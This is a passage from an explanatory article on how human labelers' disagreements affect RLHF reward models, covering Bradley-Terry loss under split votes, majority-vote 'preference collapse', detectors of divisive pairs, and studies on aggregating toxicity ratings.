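| MultiPref preferences | 4 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 3 to 5 | 74% | 69% to 75% |
| Preferences between summaries of Reddit posts | About 7.6 | 84% | About 65% |
| Sarcastic or not | 4 to 6 | 76% | 66% to 69% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 3 to 5 | 75% | 69% to 75% |
| Offensive or not | 5 | 83% | 69% |

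MultiPref's labelers appear to agree less than coin flips would, presumably because a tie counts as half a vote for each response. The coin-flip column also understates chance agreement for sarcasm and offensiveness, because most of those labels are "no". Even so, agreement is far above chance only for the Reddit summaries and perhaps the offensiveness tags.

### Error, ambiguity and values

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of the mice in a shed. Response A recommends snap traps. Response B recommends live traps and releasing the mice a few metres away. Three labelers choose A and one chooses B. The vote for B could have at least three explanations, and each would produce a different result in a follow-up.

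| Why the fourth labeler chose B | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|
| Error: they overlooked that mice released so close will probably come back | They switch to A when somebody points this out |
| Ambiguity: they took "get rid of" to mean "move out", and the others took it to mean "kill" | All four agree once they know which the user meant |
| Values: they think it is wrong to kill mice if there is another way | Neither kind of information changes their choice, and they also prefer the gentler method for rats and moles |

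Asking labelers for their reasons is a weaker test, because people readily defend choices they never made. The reasons can also combine. For example, a labeler who hates killing animals may be quicker to read "get rid of" as "move out".

Xu and Jurgens similarly group the sources of disagreement by whether they lie in the text, the task or the labeler, and ask whether each is random or systematic. A careless click is random, but a labeler's preference for gentle methods is systematic, so a model could learn to predict it.

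Showing the same pairs to the same labelers again helps separate wavering from stable differences between people. Suppose labelers match each other on 73% of pairs. If they also match their own earlier choices only 73% of the time, wavering alone could explain all the disagreement. If they match their own choices 90% of the time, much of the disagreement must come from stable differences between people. These could be differences in their values, in how they read the prompt, or in their mistaken beliefs.

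In published studies, labelers often fail to repeat their own choices. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which labelers contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people did not repeat 32% of their choices after three days. A developer needs to measure self-contradiction and disagreement between labelers on the same pairs, because how often labelers contradict themselves on hard pairs is little guide to how often they disagree with each other on easy ones.

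### Three votes against one

The reward model receives only the votes. Let d be A's score minus B's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the total error, or loss, for the four labels is:

loss = 3 × log(1 + exp(−d)) + log(1 + exp(d))

The three votes for A push d up and the vote for B pushes it down. They balance when the model gives A a probability of 3/4, which means exp(d) = 3 and d = ln 3, or about 1.10. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that, under this formula, the share of votes indicates how far apart the two scores should be.

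Many developers instead reduce the four labels to the majority's choice before training. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−d)), which keeps falling as d increases because it has no term for votes for B.

| A's lead, d | Probability of A | Average loss, all four labels | Loss, majority label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.26 | 0.01 |

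The loss is lowest at a lead of 1.10 when training uses all four labels, and it rises beyond that. If training uses only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, exactly as it would if all four labelers had chosen A.

In practice the lead won't grow forever, because the same network has to score many similar pairs and B's side will win some of them. But majority voting still exaggerates the preference. Suppose 75% of all labelers prefer snap traps to live traps, and a developer asks four of them about each of many such pairs. If the developer leaves out two-two splits, snap traps will win about 94% of the remaining pairs. The reward model then learns a 94% preference instead of the real 75%.

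The last stage of RLHF can turn even a lead of exactly ln 3 into near certainty. That stage maximizes the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the earlier model. If the earlier model was equally likely to write A or B, and A's reward is higher by d, the optimal odds of A over B are exp(d / β) to 1. For a lead of ln 3, that is 3 to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the odds are three to one, the same as the vote. With β at 0.1, they are 59,049 to one, so the model would almost never recommend live traps. Halpern and colleagues call this loss of minority views "preference collapse".

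### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores show when labelers disagree. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either one combined label per pair or all the individual labels, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

One model was trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict helpfulness scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 when labelers agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them saw a tie, and 1.22 when their preferences diverged. Zhang and colleagues call the gaps on diverging pairs akin to those on agreed pairs, which slightly overstates the similarity, since 1.22 is about halfway between the other two figures. But the gap was 1.34 on the most divisive pairs, where labelers had significant preferences on both sides and the gap would ideally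 be smaller.

Training on every label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident, even on pairs where labelers agreed. On MultiPref, the average probability the models gave to the response they scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on ties.

The researchers tested whether the gap could identify divisive pairs. For ordinary reward models, their detector treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement. They measured its performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector ranks a random pair on which labelers strongly disagreed as more divisive than a random pair on which they agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

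| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Predicts an average and a spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicts the probability of each score | Not tested | 0.648 |

The last two rows are the researchers' own designs. The "average and spread" model gives each response a bell curve of possible scores instead of one number. Training adjusts the curves until they predict the right mix of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. Labelers are likely to disagree about two responses with similar averages and wide spreads. The other design predicts how likely a response is to get each helpfulness score, and flags responses that could plausibly get both the lowest and the highest.

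These designs raised AUROC by about 0.16 on both datasets compared with the best Bradley-Terry model in each column. The "average and spread" model also predicted which response labelers would choose just as well (66.4% on MultiPref, against 66.3%).

The gain on MultiPref is less impressive than it looks, because an AUROC below 0.5 is also informative. One existing reward model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored 0.400. Treating its large gaps, rather than its small ones, as the sign of disagreement would have given 0.600, nearly as good as the new design. Nobody would have known to do this in advance, and the test had only about 55 strongly divided pairs, so chance could move any of these figures by several hundredths. The improvement on HelpSteer2 is more convincing, because reversing the ordinary models there would have gained almost nothing. Even so, the best detector there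 gets about one comparison in three wrong.

Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. One judge declared a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones. This can distort tests of finished models. Zhang and colleagues used their detector to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real requests. On 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's AI judge always preferred the response that complied. A developer who had chosen a cautious policy would have lost points on all 21.

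### What to do with a split vote

Majority voting works best when labelers disagree because of errors. If three labelers each have an independent 80% chance of finding the right answer, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Xu and Jurgens describe a refinement from 1979 that estimates each labeler's error rate and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Both methods assume there is one true label. If a quarter of labelers object to killing mice, majority voting will usually overrule them, and the 1979 method will probably rate them as unreliable.

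A developer can also drop contested pairs, which makes sense when the prompt is garbled or just a greeting and neither label would teach the model anything useful. But users will still send prompts on which labelers would disagree, and a reward model trained without contested pairs will score one response above the other anyway. Dropping every diverging pair would also remove 39% of the MultiPref dataset.

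Keeping every label preserves the share of votes without anyone having to decide who was right. It even works when each pair gets only one label, as in most of InstructGPT's data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict the share of people who would prefer response B, and rewarded each prediction like this:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted share of people who choose B, and y is 1 if the labeler chose B and 0 if not. If a quarter of people choose B, predicting 0.25 gives the highest average reward. The judge can therefore learn the share from many similar pairs with one label each.

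The researchers compared two ways of distributing 50,000 labels. Judges trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for those trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. This favours labelling more pairs over collecting more labels per pair, but the two groups of judges also used different training methods, and the labels came from a language model playing randomly chosen characters. A developer who needs to know why people disagree would still have to collect several labels for some pairs.

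Keeping every label has the drawback of counting mistakes as opinions. A labeler who overlooked that the mice would come back has as much influence as one who objects to killing them.

Predicting a distribution of scores, as Zhang and colleagues did, lets a developer find likely disagreements without paying several people to judge every pair. The developer can then treat those pairs differently, for example by training the model to ask what the user wants. But detection is still poor, and a developer can't tell from a wide spread of scores what caused it.

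Some researchers go further and try to make the model's own answers as varied as people's. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers have attempted this for human values. Such variety could suit requests for stories or gift ideas, but it is unsuitable for factual questions. If one labeler in four wrongly believes that landlords can evict people without a court order, a model that matched the labelers would give that wrong answer to one tenant in four.

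Fitting separate models to groups or individuals is attractive when differences are stable, because a user who hates killing animals could then get the live traps. In a version Xu and Jurgens describe, a developer chooses the make-up of a simulated jury and a model predicts each juror's vote, which at least makes it clear whose judgment counts. But most individuals supply too few labels to train on, and members of the same group disagree with each other. The alphas of 0.33 to 0.44 that Ali and colleagues found all measured agreement within a group. Halpern and colleagues also warn that models tailored too closely to individuals could create echo chambers.

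Halpern and colleagues propose a compromise that doesn't require dividing labelers into groups. They train several reward models and weight them so that, for each pair of answers, the share of weight on models preferring an answer matches the share of labelers who prefer it. In the mice example, reward models holding a quarter of the weight should prefer B. The developer can then train a separate language model with each reward model and show users several answers, let them pick a style, or choose a model at random.

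In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models together matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks the majority's answer. Such a model is easy to beat, because it always gets the size of the minority wrong. A single Bradley-Terry model that gave A a probability of 75% would match the mice vote perfectly. The stronger argument for several reward models is that each can represent a consistent set of preferences, so the language model can still give the minority's preferred answers after the last stage of training.

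But those views may not belong to any real group. If labelers split three to one on each of two pairs, the dissenter may be the same person both times or a different person each time. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of preferences fit the same vote shares, so nobody can recover the real groups from the shares alone.

### How the choice changes a trained model

Picking a single winner can introduce preferences that nobody had. Chua and colleagues asked Malaysian participants to judge responses A, B and C to 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. At least two of the three accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. But when the researchers kept only the most often accepted response to each prompt, A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14.

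Chua and colleagues present this as a loss of valid answers, but some of it probably results from tie-breaking. On 44 prompts, no response was ahead of the others, and B received more acceptances than A overall (220 against 212). Giving every tie to the earliest letter would produce a lead like A's. The researchers don't say how they broke ties. They didn't train a model on the results, but if they had, the tie-breaking rule might have influenced it more than the participants' opinions did.

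Ali and colleagues did train models. Their participants gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. The researchers combined the ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small models. These models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their makers had either removed their safety training or never added any. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. In the table, the number of labels is an estimate from the paper's totals.

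| How the researchers combined the ratings | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses with unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods can make models safer.

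The five training sets were not all the same size, which limits what the experiment shows. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as majority voting, and the unanimous set had only 260 labels because people disagreed about roughly 85% of responses. The paper doesn't describe any attempt to make the sets equally large, so training on unanimous ratings may have worked poorly simply because there were too few of them.

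Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one label per response. Averaging did much better than majority voting, although it also hides disagreement. For example, ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. The improvement seems to have come from using all the ratings, whether or not the minority's view remained visible.

Majority voting did barely better than one person's rating, probably because the researchers broke ties at random. With about three ratings per response on a five-point scale, many responses have no most common rating. Majority voting might do better with a yes/no question and more labelers.

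The researchers' method of combining labels mattered more than whose labels they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, while the difference between models trained on averaged ratings and those trained on majority votes was 0.071. Both effects could differ in large commercial models, which already have extensive safety training and far more labels.
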